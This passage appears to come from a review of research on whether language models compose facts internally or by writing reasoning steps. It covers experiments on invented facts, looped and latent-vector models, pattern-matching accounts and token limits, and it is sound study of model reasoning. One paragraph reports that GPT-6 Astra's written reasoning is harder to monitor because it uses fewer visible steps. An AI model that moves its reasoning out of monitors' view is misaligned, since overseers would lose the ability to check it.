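Researchers can rule out memorisation more completely by testing models on made-up facts. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, taught models such facts by fine-tuning them, which means training them further on a small set of new text. The table shows how accurately the models answered questions without writing any steps.

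| Where the two facts came from | Accuracy on the combined question |
|---|---|
| Both invented, in separate training documents | Chance level |
| Both invented, in the same training document | Above chance |
| Both invented, in the prompt | Above chance |
| First invented, second learned in ordinary training | About 20% |

The first experiment used facts about 693 invented couples. The models learned from separate documents, for example, that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. For 450 of the couples, the training text also included the combined question ("In which city was Russ's spouse born?") and its answer, to encourage the models to learn the general method. Balesni and colleagues then asked the combined question about the other 243 couples.

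All four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, learned the single facts and could usually combine them when they wrote out the steps. Without written steps, they did no better than chance. Balesni and colleagues also found that the two open-weight models gave the right city about the same probability as a city picked at random from the other answers.

They next tried to fix the failure by changing the model's internals. If the only problem were facts stored in the wrong order, about half of the pairs should be in the right order by luck, and accuracy should be around 50%. To put every pair in the right order, they trained the marriages into layers 0 to 12 of Llama 3 8B and the birthplaces into layers 12 to 24. Accuracy stayed near chance. They also rewarded the model during training for representing the spouse in layer 10. It learned to do so for the couples in the training questions but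 not for new ones. Retrieving the spouse too late is therefore at most part of why composition fails.

The models did better when both facts were in one document or in the prompt. In the prompt version, Balesni and colleagues mixed the two relevant facts with facts about ten other couples, and the model had to find the right pair without further training. A shared document is weaker evidence of composition, because a model that reads about Russ and Showing in one passage can link the two without going through Hay.

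The most important experiment combined an invented fact with a real one. For instance, Llama 3 8B learned that the favourite programming language of an invented person, Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, is Scala, and it already had the fact that Martin Odersky created Scala. Balesni and colleagues then asked it who created her favourite programming language. They repeated this with 17 sets of invented facts and 63 types of question. The model recalled over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, and it answered about 20% of the combined questions correctly without writing out steps. If it could answer correctly only when it recalled the real fact, it combined the two facts in roughly three in ten of the cases where it could have.

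A success of this kind is strong evidence of composition because no text connects Nadia Hassan-Virtanen with Martin Odersky. The model cannot have memorised the answer or learned an association between the two names in training. Guessing is still possible when a question has few plausible answers, but the model gave the right answers far more probability than answers shuffled between questions. The only remaining explanation is that the model connected her name to his through Scala.

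A failure proves much less than a success, because it shows only that one model did not compose one set of facts learned in one way. Many features of the experiment could be responsible. Fine-tuning may store facts in a form that is harder to use than the form produced by thousands of exposures in ordinary training. The number of combined examples in the training data can also matter, and Balesni and colleagues kept it fixed. If they had stopped after the first experiment, they might have concluded that these models cannot compose at all, which the Scala experiment showed to be false.

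### Why one new fact works and two do not

Balesni and colleagues could not explain this difference, but they suggested that a network may represent Hay differently when Hay is an answer than when Hay is the subject of a question. The first lookup would then produce a vector that the second could not use.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, found something similar in eight-layer networks they trained from scratch on invented symbols. The networks learned every individual fact, but only some of the facts also appeared in two-hop training questions. After long training, a network could answer a new two-hop question if the question's second fact had been the second hop in other questions, even if the network had only seen the first fact alone. If the second fact had only appeared alone, accuracy stayed near chance no matter how long training continued.

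The networks failed some two-hop questions because training on single facts never taught their upper layers to look anything up. When a network answers a single-hop question, its lower layers find the answer and its upper layers only pass it to the output. In a two-hop question, the lower layers find the bridge entity correctly, but the upper layers have not learned the second fact in a form they can use. When Zhang and colleagues trained the upper layers further, giving them the single facts as vectors instead of tokens, the networks improved substantially on the questions they had failed.

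This pattern fits the invented couples and the Scala experiment. Hay's birthplace appeared in the networks' training data only as a single fact. Ordinary text probably combines the creator of Scala with many other facts, so Llama 3 8B may already have been able to look up the creator in its later layers. This explanation is plausible but not established, because Zhang and colleagues worked with much smaller networks.

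### Models that reuse their layers

Looped models could avoid both problems, because a result found late in one pass through the layers can feed into the early layers on the next pass, before the model writes a token. Nanbeige4.2-3B, for example, runs its 22 layers twice. An ordinary 22-layer network would fail if it identified Lennon in layer 15 but could look up his spouse only in layer 5. The looped model would reach layer 5 again with Lennon already in the vector, and could look up his spouse then.

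Zhang and colleagues tested this idea by giving the top four layers of their network the same weights as the bottom four. Both hops then used the same layers, so the second hop could also use what the network had learned from single facts. The looped network answered every type of two-hop question, including those on which the ordinary network had stayed near chance.

Looped models differ in how many passes they make and in whether the user can choose the number. Raschka describes Ouro-Thinking 2.6B, from ByteDance, which applies 48 layers four times, for a total of 192. In the model from *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025), the user chooses the number of loops. Its scores on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages, levelled off after about eight loops, but its scores on arithmetic and programming problems kept improving with more. *Beyond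 Parameters*, another 2025 paper he discusses, found that looping hardly changed how much information a network could store but improved its performance on multi-step mathematics. Extra loops seem to help a model use the information it has stored, but not store more. Nanbeige's developers found that a third pass added little and made training slower and less stable.

Looping attracted wide attention in 2026 because of GPT-6 Astra. Two days before OpenAI released the model, the news site The Information reported, citing inside information, that it uses "recurrent depth", another name for looping. OpenAI has not confirmed this, and its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, does not describe the architecture. The announcement does say that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's, and attributes this partly to Astra's ability to solve problems with fewer written steps.

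OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that the depth of computation in the company's frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Raschka thinks Astra very likely uses some form of looping, but he notes that Pachocki's statement would also fit a model with twice as many ordinary layers. If Pachocki is right, Astra performs at most twice as many sequential operations per token as GPT-4 did. Its success on questions it answers without writing out steps would then have to come mostly from better use of that depth.

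### Traces made of vectors

Other designs, called latent-trace models, pass a vector rather than a token to the next forward pass, and a vector can hold much more information. Such a model may write nothing before its answer, but it still gets extra forward passes, so its success would not show what an ordinary model can do in a single pass.

In *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, Liang and Pan (2026) studied a method of this kind called CODI, which trains one network in two roles. As a teacher, the network writes out every step, and as a student, it produces a fixed number of vectors (six here) and then the answer. Training pushes the student's internal state just before the answer towards the teacher's. Liang and Pan examined whether the six vectors contain the steps.

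The test problems were chains of arithmetic in which each result depends on the last:

new result = (previous result × next input + 1) mod 50

"Mod 50" means the remainder after division by 50. With inputs 3, 4 and 7, the first hop gives 3 × 4 + 1 = 13. The second gives 13 × 7 + 1 = 92, which is 42 mod 50. A model that works step by step should represent 13 before it answers 42.

On two-hop problems, Liang and Pan could read the intermediate result from the latent vectors, and they also showed that the network used it. They changed the second input, which made the answer wrong, and then restored one vector at a time from the original run. Restoring the vector at the marker that opens the latent trace brought accuracy back to 100%. Restoring one of the first two latent vectors recovered about 70% to 80%, and restoring a later one had no effect. The network had done the useful computation early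 and did not need all six steps. The last input reached the answer position directly, by a separate route.

Liang and Pan tested problems with up to 31 hops. Both intermediate results appeared on three-hop problems, but with four or more hops, usually only the last one or two did, so the network was no longer working through the whole chain.

The network could often do this and still answer correctly because multiplication mod 50 can erase differences between earlier results. If the next input is 10, a previous result of 3 gives 31, and a previous result of 8 gives 81, which is also 31 mod 50, so the network does not need to distinguish the two. After several such steps, the answer depends mainly on the last few inputs, and a network can do well by tracking only those.

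When the modulus is a prime number instead of 50, multiplying two different results by the same nonzero number never makes them equal, so the early inputs continue to matter. On these problems, accuracy fell and the intermediate results could no longer be read from the vectors. On long problems, the latent trace in Liang and Pan's main model worked best when much of the chain did not affect the answer. That model had only three layers, and a larger one might learn to follow the whole chain.

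## The view that traces mostly reproduce patterns learned in training

According to the pattern-matching view, a model generates each written step based on its resemblance to solutions in its training data. If so, its traces will usually be right on familiar problems but may look just as convincing when they are wrong.

### Fragments of earlier solutions

*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) made an early case for this view. It tested GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on long multiplication, on logic puzzles about who lives in which house, and on a dynamic programming problem. Dynamic programming builds the solution to a large problem from solutions to smaller ones. In this problem, the models had to choose numbers from a list to make the largest possible sum without choosing two neighbours. For the list 3, 5, 4, the best choice is 3 and 4.

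Accuracy was high on the smallest problems and fell to almost zero as the problems grew. GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right. To give a model enough practice, Dziri and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications, 142,000 list problems and 41,000 puzzles. The model was then nearly perfect on problems of the sizes it had trained on but failed on larger ones. Training on full written solutions produced the same pattern. Much longer training on multiplication, which cost $90,000, did not help.

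They concluded that the models match fragments of solutions they saw in training. To multiply 7 by 49 on paper, a person works out 7 × 9 = 63, writes 3 and carries 6, then works out 7 × 4 = 28 and adds the 6 to get 34, so the answer is 343. A model that has seen 7 × 19 worked out has already seen the fragment with 7 × 9 and the carried 6. In the experiments, the fragments a problem required had appeared much more often in the training data when the model got the problem right. This is only a correlation, though, and practice on a fragment would also help a model that had learned to compute it properly.

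Correct answers with faulty working are stronger evidence for this view. On four-digit by two-digit multiplications, a size missing from the fine-tuning data, 82.3% of the correct final answers came with at least one error in the working. Dziri and colleagues suggest that the model had memorised many products from its pretraining text, which contains far more products than intermediate steps.

The failure on larger problems has another possible explanation. If a model makes a mistake on each step with probability ε, and never recovers from one, its chance of getting n steps right is

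(1 − ε)ⁿ

If each step has an independent 1% chance of error, the chance of getting every step right is 90% for 10 steps and 37% for 100. Dziri and colleagues use a version of this argument to show that errors build up quickly, but it applies equally to a system that carries out every step and occasionally makes a mistake. The argument also assumes that a model recovers from a mistake only by luck, whereas current models often go back and correct their work. The models in these experiments are several generations old, so their scores are only of historical interest.

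### Shifting letters in DataAlchemy

Nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly what data GPT-4 was trained on. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by training models from scratch on strings of letters, in a setting they call DataAlchemy. Its two main operations are a letter shift, which moves each letter 13 places through the alphabet (APPLE becomes NCCYR), and a position shift, which moves the first letter to the end (APPLE becomes PPLEA). In the main test, each problem requires two operations in a given order, and the model writes the intermediate string before the answer.

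On pairs of operations that had appeared in training, the models got the whole chain right every time. On a new pair made from familiar operations, they got it right 0.01% of the time. Scoring the steps and answers separately gave odd results:

| Pairs in training | Pair in the test | Correct steps | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All except two letter shifts | Two letter shifts | 100% | 0.01% |
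| Letter shift, then position shift | Position shift, then letter shift | 0% | 100% |

Shifting the letters twice moves each one 26 places in total, so APPLE should come back as APPLE. The models did the first shift correctly but then, according to Zhao and colleagues, followed the most similar chain from training, which ended with a position shift.

In the other test, the order of the steps doesn't affect the answer. APPLE becomes CCYRN either way, but the intermediate string should be PPLEA. A model that follows the order from its training writes NCCYR instead and still reaches the correct answer.

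Zhao and colleagues also changed the length and format of the problems. Models trained on four-letter strings failed on strings of three or five letters, often because they added or dropped letters to get back to four. Models trained on chains with a fixed number of steps did poorly on chains with a different number. Inserting a meaningless token into the question also lowered accuracy. Zhao and colleagues conclude that written reasoning is "a brittle mirage" outside the training distribution, the range of cases the training data represents.

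In both tests, the models could fit the training data without learning the intended rule. In the first test, every training example that began with a letter shift continued with a position shift, so a model could learn to always follow one with the other and never make a mistake in training. In the second test, the model had seen only one pair, so it could ignore the instructions. With only two operations, leaving out one pair removes much of the evidence that each instruction matters separately. Ordinary text contains far more operations and combinations.

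The models could handle the new kind of problem after fine-tuning with a tiny share of examples of it (a ratio of 0.00015). Zhao and colleagues take this as further evidence that models depend on similar examples. It could also mean that the models already had the operations and lacked only evidence about how to combine them.

To support the general claim, Zhao and colleagues prove a limit on how badly a model can do on new problems:

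test error ≤ training error + 2B × Δ + a term that shrinks as the training data grows

B is the largest error possible on a single problem. Δ measures how much the test problems differ from the training problems, from 0 if they have the same distribution to 1 if they do not overlap. The formula guarantees good results when Δ is small. But the error can never exceed B, so the formula provides no information once Δ reaches one half. Δ is 1 for an entirely new pair of operations, so the theorem does not predict the failures in the experiments.

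### Pattern matching as substitution

The term "pattern matching" is often used so vaguely that it can explain any result after the fact. *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025) defines it exactly, based on which parts of an input a learner can safely swap.

Suppose a shop assigns each customer to a price band based on their age group and town, then sets the price based on the band and the product. This is a two-hop problem because the learner has to get from the customer to the band and from the band to the price. The learner sees the customers, products and prices, but not the bands.

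| Customer | Product | Price | In the training data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student from Leeds | Book | £8 | Yes |
| Pensioner from York | Book | £8 | Yes |
| Student from Leeds | Lamp | £15 | Yes |
| Pensioner from York | Lamp | £15 | No, but substitution gives the answer |
| Student from Hull | Mug | £5 | Yes |
| Student from Hull | Lamp | Unknown | No, and substitution cannot help |

The student from Leeds and the pensioner from York pay the same for a book. If the learner treats them as interchangeable, it can infer that the pensioner will also pay £15 for a lamp. The student from Hull has bought nothing the others have bought, so the learner has no evidence about who would pay the same as that student.

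Two fragments of input are functionally k-equivalent if they appear in at least k shared contexts in the training data and give the same output in all of them. Here the fragments are the two customers, the only shared context is the book, and k is 1. With a higher k, the match is less likely to be a coincidence. The coverage of a training set is every input that a learner can reach from a training example by swapping equivalent fragments. Chang and colleagues define pattern matching as generalisation within this coverage, so researchers can work out before any test which questions a pattern matcher could answer.

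Experiments tested the idea on small GPT-2 models trained from scratch. Each hop used a random table, so the models could not rely on regularities such as those of arithmetic. With 50 symbols, accuracy on inputs outside the coverage stayed at about 2%, which is chance level. Inside the coverage, the models learned faster when the training data contained more shared contexts, and one shared context was rarely enough in practice.

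### How much data substitution needs

A model that relies on substitution needs a great deal of training data. Chang and colleagues prove that for a two-hop task with n symbols, the number of examples required grows roughly as n^c, where

c = 2.5 − 0.5/k

This gives an exponent of 2 if one shared context is enough and 2.25 if the learner needs two. The exponent approaches 2.5 as k increases. In the experiments it was 2.26. The last column below shows what the measured exponents imply.

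| Task | Exponent | Increase in data for ten times as many symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Two hops, no trace | 2.26 | About 180 times |
| Three hops, no trace | 2.58 | About 380 times |
| Three hops, with a trace | 1.76 | About 58 times |

Larger models did not need less data. The exponents were about the same for models with 68 million and 1.5 billion parameters, which fits the earlier finding that Llama models with 70 and 405 billion parameters had similar compositionality gaps.

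Written steps helped considerably. When Chang and colleagues trained models to write the intermediate result, the exponents for two, three and five hops became almost identical. A trace turns a chain into a series of single hops, so the model can learn each table separately and needs to see fewer combinations.

Traces did not fully solve a problem that Chang and colleagues call path ambiguity, which arises when one part of the input affects the answer in two ways. Suppose the shop also charges for delivery according to the customer's town. The student from Leeds and the pensioner from York still share a price band but no longer pay the same total. A learner can now swap only customers from the same town without changing the total, so it gets much less evidence that the student and the pensioner share a band.

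Without traces, GPT-2 models failed to master this kind of task even when the training data contained about 50,000 of the 61,000 possible combinations of familiar hops. Extremely long training raised accuracy to 96%, but the models still represented the intermediate result differently for each value of the repeated input. In the example, they would learn a separate set of price bands for every town. Training on written steps improved accuracy, but not to the perfect scores models reached on the ordinary two-hop task, and the internal representations remained partly separate. Many planning problems have the same structure as this task, because an early choice can affect several later ones.

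### Finer steps and new problem sizes

*Beyond In-Distribution Success* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared models trained on questions and answers alone with models trained on questions and full written solutions. Training on the written solutions helped with new cases, though it should have helped little if traces only reproduced templates.

Wang and colleagues trained small models from scratch on two tasks. The first was to count the routes along a row of squares, moving one, two or three squares at a time and avoiding forbidden squares. The number of routes to an open square is the sum of the route counts for the three squares before it. The second was to find the length of the longest increasing sequence within a list of numbers. They also fine-tuned Phi-3.5-mini, a small pretrained model, to recover equations from examples and apply them to new values.

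| Task | Familiar cases, no trace | New cases, no trace | Familiar cases, with trace | New cases, with trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting routes | 83% | 21% | 100% | 81% |
| Increasing sequences | 97% | 14% | 99.5% | 75% |
| Equations, first version | 39% | 2% | 100% | 96% |
| Equations, second version | 49% | 13% | 95% | 91% |

Wang and colleagues summarise accuracy without traces as about 80% on familiar cases and 10% on new ones, although the figures in the table average 67% and 12%. More data did not close the gap between familiar and new cases. On the first two tasks, models trained without traces on up to 10 million examples were nearly perfect on familiar cases but got only about 30% of the new ones right.

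Finer steps also improved results. When Wang and colleagues randomly deleted steps from the training solutions, accuracy on new cases fell as they deleted more. Keeping only 30% to 50% was particularly harmful. Part of the benefit came from repeating information. In the first version of the equation task, accuracy on new cases was 95% when the trace copied the relevant facts next to each step and 13% when it did not.

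The test was fairly easy in one respect, because the new cases fell between sizes the models had already seen, while Dziri and colleagues tested larger problems. For routes, the models trained on rows of 20 and 40 squares and were tested on rows of 30. For sequences, they trained on lists of 4 and 16 numbers and were tested on lists of 10.

The explanation for the improvement also partly supports the pattern-matching view. A row of 30 squares is new as a whole, but each step in solving it is the same small addition the model practised on other rows. Wang and colleagues describe a trace as turning an unfamiliar problem into familiar ones. *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought* (2026) similarly shows mathematically that a trace is guaranteed to help when it brings the test cases close to what the model saw in training.

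### Training on compressed traces

Developers often shorten the traces they train on, to save tokens. Matsutani, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Zipping the Thought*, compared two ways of doing so with full traces. Their problems were chains of additions, subtractions and multiplications, with every result reduced to its remainder after division by 23. Suppose a problem starts with 1, multiplies it by 3, by 4 and by 2, and then subtracts 1:

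| Type of trace | What the model learns to write |
|---|---|
| Explicit | 1 × 3 = 3; 3 × 4 = 12; 12 × 2 = 1; 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Combined in pairs | 1 × 3 × 4 = 12; 12 × 2 − 1 = 0 |
| First of each pair omitted | 3 × 4 = 12; 1 − 1 = 0 |

(12 × 2 is 24, which leaves a remainder of 1.) A combined trace includes every operation but leaves out half of the results. When a trace omits steps, the model has to do half of the operations without writing them at all.

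Matsutani and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with up to 14 billion parameters on problems with 8, 16 or 24 operations. The models needed more training examples when the steps were coarser. Repeating a small set of examples 64 times improved results when steps were combined but worsened them when steps were omitted, probably because the models memorised the examples. Coarser steps also required more data when the researchers rewrote the solutions to ordinary mathematics problems.

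The fine-tuned models could then solve much longer problems. On problems with 96 operations, four times the longest training length, Qwen2.5-3B was right 94% of the time with explicit steps, 92% with combined steps and 88% with omitted steps. Llama 3.2 3B scored 79%, 91% and 82%, so explicit steps were not always best once a model had enough training. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that a trace can only copy whole solutions from training.

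But after the same kind of training, models that had learned to work in pairs could solve long problems only when the number of operations was even. On odd numbers they scored close to chance, even at 25 operations. An odd number leaves one operation over at the end, and the models had never seen an operation on its own or learned to split the pairs.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems and is rewarded for correct answers, fixed this. Matsutani and colleagues trained the models further on problems with an odd number of operations, from 9 to 15, without showing them solutions. The models then solved odd problems with up to 103 operations. Among the models that had learned to combine operations in pairs, Qwen did the leftover operation on its own, while Llama kept to its template by adding a multiplication by 1 to complete the pair. Reinforcement learning improved models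 that had trained on these compressed traces, but not models that had trained on answers alone.

### New combinations after reinforcement learning

Other experiments suggest that models recombine skills better after reinforcement learning than after imitating solutions. In *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026), models that had only imitated three-step solutions got 4.8% of new four-step combinations right. Reinforcement learning on three-step problems raised this to 42.6%, while the same amount of training on single steps added only about 10 percentage points. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that practice on chained tasks improved both those tasks and the single skills, but practice on single skills barely improved chained tasks. Both papers' results suggest that chaining steps is partly a separate skill from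 performing each step.

*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) used Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. The experimenters removed every training problem with a solution of the form A/B + C, along with its four-number extensions. The models still learned to produce these solutions. After training on problems with three or four numbers, they also solved about 40% of six-number problems at least once in 32 attempts.

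The form of the training traces also affects the result. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) reports that fine-tuned models did better on several benchmarks when their training data excluded traces that kept branching into new approaches without pursuing them. Models evidently copy habits as well as facts from the traces they train on. *Learning Composable Chains-of-Thought* (2025) reports that writing the traces for separate skills in a format designed for joining them raised accuracy on text problems that combined three skills from 82.3% to 86.7%, without any combined examples.

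### From small networks to frontier models

Most of this evidence comes from small models and artificial tasks. In *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, a blog post about the DataAlchemy experiments, Goedecke objects that a model with about 600,000 parameters is too small to support conclusions about reasoning models. He also argues that shifting letters is computation rather than reasoning, because the model only has to follow a fixed procedure. He thinks reasoning involves choosing between approaches and changing direction when one fails.

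Model size alone is not a strong objection, because Zhao and colleagues found similar results in models with up to 3 billion parameters trained from scratch, and in Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 14B after fine-tuning on the letter tasks. The objection about choice is stronger, though it applies more to general claims about reasoning than to claims about composition. Following a fixed procedure in which each step uses the previous result is composition, whether or not it also counts as reasoning.

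Training is a more important difference than size. Frontier models are trained on hugely varied text and then on many problems through reinforcement learning, whereas the DataAlchemy models were trained on a handful of chains. Fine-tuning a large model on the same letter tasks does not remove this difference, because narrow examples can teach a narrow habit. In the experiments with invented facts, models that could not combine two fine-tuned facts sometimes combined one with a fact from ordinary training, so fine-tuning results may not apply to what models learn in ordinary training.

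The view is also hard to test on frontier models because, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge, outsiders cannot measure how much a question differs from the unpublished training data. Proponents can therefore always explain a success by supposing that the model saw something similar in training, and a failure by supposing that it did not.

Researchers can still check whether the written steps affect the answer. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes an experiment on large open-weight reasoning models in which 30% to 60% of the steps had little effect on the answers to mathematics questions. Some of those steps may be imitation, but others may be checks, which change nothing when the earlier work is correct.

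### Can a model do both?

Pattern matching excludes composition by definition if it means answering without carrying out the steps, but the definition by Chang and colleagues allows it. When their GPT-2 models learned the two-hop task, inputs with the same intermediate result developed similar internal vectors, and further tests showed that the models used these vectors to produce the answer. In the shop example, the model would have worked out the price bands although no training example mentioned them. It would then use the band to find the price, which is latent composition learned through pattern matching.

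A written trace can also use learned patterns to carry out a new calculation. Someone who multiplies 7 by 49 on paper recalls that 7 × 9 = 63 rather than adding up sevens. Each step is a familiar pattern, but the whole calculation may be new, and later steps still depend on earlier results. The models that counted routes on rows of a new length did much the same.

Some successes appear to go beyond substitution. The model that linked an invented person to the creator of Scala had never seen her name and "Scala" lead to the same answer in a shared context, so it probably relied on something other than substitution. Chang and colleagues suggest that a model might also generalise by learning a property of an operation, such as that order does not matter in addition, or by reusing one operation at different points in a chain, as looped networks can.

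Pattern matching differs from composition when a model reaches its answer without using the intermediate result, as when it links *Hamlet* directly to Stratford. This may also happen when a correct product follows faulty working. Researchers can test for it by changing an intermediate result in the trace, for example from 63 to 64, and letting the model continue. If the model is using its written steps, the error should carry through to the answer unless the model corrects it. If the answer stays the same without any correction, the model probably reached it some other way.

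## Does accuracy fall when the trace is shorter than the problem requires?

If models need written steps to solve problems, each problem should have a minimum trace length for a given model, and problems with more steps should have longer minimums. The model should fail when the token limit is below the minimum and be unaffected by limits above it.

Suppose a model has to write one token per hop to follow a ten-hop chain. A limit of 20 tokens should not affect its accuracy, but with a limit of five, it can answer correctly only by working out the other five hops in its internal activations or by guessing. If the trace had no effect on the answer, the five-token limit should not lower accuracy either.

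### GPT-5.2 on three hard problems

Tomlinson and colleagues tested this prediction on majority, triplet matching and graph reachability, the three problems for which they had proved that the trace must grow with the input. They used six input sizes from 5 to 101, measured in bits, list entries or points in a graph, depending on the problem. For each size they generated 250 problems with the answer "yes" and 250 with "no", so guessing would score about 50%.

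A rough estimate did not help with the majority task because, at 101 bits, every string had either 50 or 51 ones, and a count off by one could give the wrong answer. In the reachability task, the "no" graphs consisted of two halves with no links between them. The "yes" graphs had a path through about half of the points, plus random links that probably created shorter routes.

The first experiment compared GPT-5.2 with its reasoning turned off and at low, medium and high effort. Without reasoning, accuracy fell quickly to chance as the inputs grew, though the model could find the largest number in a list almost perfectly. At all three effort levels it was nearly perfect on the hard problems, and its reasoning tokens grew roughly in proportion to the input. Gemini 2.5 Pro also fell to guessing with its smallest budget, 128 tokens. When it could choose its own trace length, it used 8,000 to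 9,000 tokens on majority and triplet matching at the largest size, but its accuracy on majority still dropped to about 75%.

Growth in token use is only weak evidence of a minimum, because a model may write more about a longer list out of habit. Limiting the trace is a better test. With hidden reasoning turned off, Tomlinson and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 for a visible trace of exactly 50, 100 or 200 words. On triplet matching and reachability, the results for the largest inputs were as follows:

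| Visible trace | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | About chance |
| 50 or 100 words | Better than with no trace, but well short of perfect |
| 200 words | Nearly perfect |
| Step by step, with no limit | High, with a trace that grew roughly in proportion to the input |

Majority gave no clear result, because GPT-5.2 often refused to count the bits one at a time or jumped to a wrong total.

On triplet matching, when its traces had no length limit, the model often used the linear strategy described earlier, writing down the partner each number needed. This helps explain why 100 words were too few. The strategy takes at least a word or two per number, so 200 words are barely enough for a list of 101, and a list of 1,000 would take about 2,000 words at the same rate.

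However, the random lists allowed a much shorter method. In all but the shortest "yes" lists, each number had a nearly 40% chance of having a partner. A model could check ten numbers, answer "no" if it found no match, and be right more than 99% of the time, however long the list was. The proof that the trace must grow does not rule this out, because it applies only to methods that answer correctly on every possible input. The failures at 50 and 100 words therefore reflect GPT-5.2's strategy, and a model with a better one might have needed fewer words.

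The model succeeded with 200 words, but its hidden reasoning on the same problems used more tokens than this. Tomlinson and colleagues take this as a sign that its ordinary reasoning is significantly inefficient.

### A threshold for each question

The term "token complexity" comes from work on ordinary mathematics questions. Lee, Che and Peng (2025), in *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?*, proposed that a model answers a question correctly if its response reaches a certain length and incorrectly if it is shorter. This threshold is specific to the model and the question, unlike the worst-case measure that Tomlinson and colleagues use.

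To find the thresholds, Lee, Che and Peng gave models 31 different prompts on three sets of mathematics problems. Some prompts set a maximum number of words, letters or steps. Others asked for bullet points, abbreviations or Chinese. These are some of the results for GPT-4o on MMLU-Pro Math, a set of multiple-choice questions:

| Instruction | Average output tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Give only the final answer | 10 | 42% |
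| Do not use proper grammar | 189 | 79% |
| Use only numbers or equations | 222 | 79% |
| Be concise | 415 | 80% |
| Think step by step | 586 | 81% |

GPT-4o's accuracy fell by only two percentage points when it wrote two thirds less, but by nearly forty when it wrote no steps. Almost all the prompts fell on a single curve relating length to accuracy, so the style of a trace seemed to matter much less than its length. The exceptions were mostly weaker models on harder questions. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, scored 74% when it thought step by step but 63% when it could use only numbers and equations.

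Individual questions often had a sharp length threshold for correct answers. On one competition problem, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right with nearly every prompt that produced a response longer than about 53 tokens and wrong with nearly every prompt that produced a shorter one. Differences in question difficulty cannot explain this pattern because the question stayed the same. Across models and datasets, the best threshold for each question correctly classified 90% to 97% of responses as right or wrong.

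That figure overstates how sharp the thresholds are. Lee, Che and Peng fitted each threshold to the same responses they used to test it. A question that a model always gets right or always gets wrong also fits some threshold perfectly, but provides no evidence that length matters. The sorting worked best on GSM8K, the grade-school problems, where models got most questions right anyway.

If the thresholds are roughly correct, ordinary traces are several times longer than necessary. GPT-4o used 266 tokens per question on GSM8K when it reasoned step by step, while the estimated minimum averaged 24. Across all the models and datasets, the possible reduction in tokens ranged from a factor of 2.6 to 11, but asking for concise answers reduced them by a factor of 1.5 at most. Achieving the full reduction would require knowing in advance how many tokens each question needed.

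### Slack in the traces of reasoning models

Models trained to write long traces can also use shorter ones on easier problems with little loss of accuracy. In *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence*, a model with 7 billion parameters kept at least 95% of its uncapped accuracy on GSM8K with only 256 reasoning tokens. It did the same on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, but the estimate of the budget it needed there was very uncertain (256 to 4,096 tokens) because it was based on only 200 problems. The limit applied only to tokens before the end-of-reasoning marker, so the model may have continued its working in the answer and used more than 256 tokens to reason.

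The same model had no such slack on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a much harder contest. It finished 56.5% of its traces within 10,000 tokens, and 96.5% of those led to the right answer, compared with 11.5% of the unfinished traces. With more tokens, some of the unfinished traces might have reached the right answer, but others may have been stuck in loops, which are common in models of this type.

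Larger models lose accuracy too when the limit is tight enough. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) compared six models at limits from about 1,000 to 32,000 tokens. Accuracy fell substantially as the limit tightened, but it generally fell less in models that already wrote short traces. The same limit is stricter for a model that writes longer traces. Without a tight limit, Gemini 3 Flash averaged 4,844 tokens per question and Qwen 3.6 Plus averaged 18,099, so a limit of 8,000 would leave many of Gemini's traces untouched but cut short most of Qwen's reasoning.

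### Does the minimum grow with the number of steps?

If the trace is carrying out steps in sequence, the necessary length should depend more on the number of steps than on other kinds of difficulty, which a threshold alone does not show. In *Critical Thinking*, Lee, Rush and Vafa (2025) separated the number of steps from the number of possible states, using tasks that a finite automaton can solve. In a task about people swapping objects, for example, more swaps add steps, while more objects add possible states.

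The models could write as much as they liked, and their responses were grouped by length. In every combination of model and task, accuracy peaked at some length, called the critical length. Across 11 models, this length had an average correlation of 0.80 with the number of steps and only 0.23 with the number of states. We would expect this difference if models use the trace to keep track of a changing state. But the models chose their own lengths, so they may have written one line per step whether or not they needed to. The critical length can also be well above the minimum the problem requires.

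*Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) controlled the number of steps directly by setting how many times a small looped network repeated its layers before answering. The network's task was to decide whether one point in a graph is reachable from another. It solved N-hop problems almost perfectly with at least N repetitions, but its accuracy fell to chance with one fewer. The network had trained on problems of up to five hops, and this pattern held up to eight. At ten hops, it failed regardless of the number of repetitions.

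This is the clearest threshold in any of these experiments, and the network wrote no steps. It needed enough sequential computation, not text. The threshold still depends on the method the network learned, since the jump-doubling networks of Sanford and colleagues needed fewer layers than the number of hops when chains were long.

### Why longer traces can do worse

Accuracy often peaks at a middle trace length and then falls, contrary to the simple prediction that it should stay level once the trace is long enough. In *When More is Less*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) generated 60 solutions of varying length to each of a set of difficult mathematics questions. Accuracy was highest at 14 steps for a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters and at 4 steps for one with 72 billion. For a given model, the best length was longer for harder questions.

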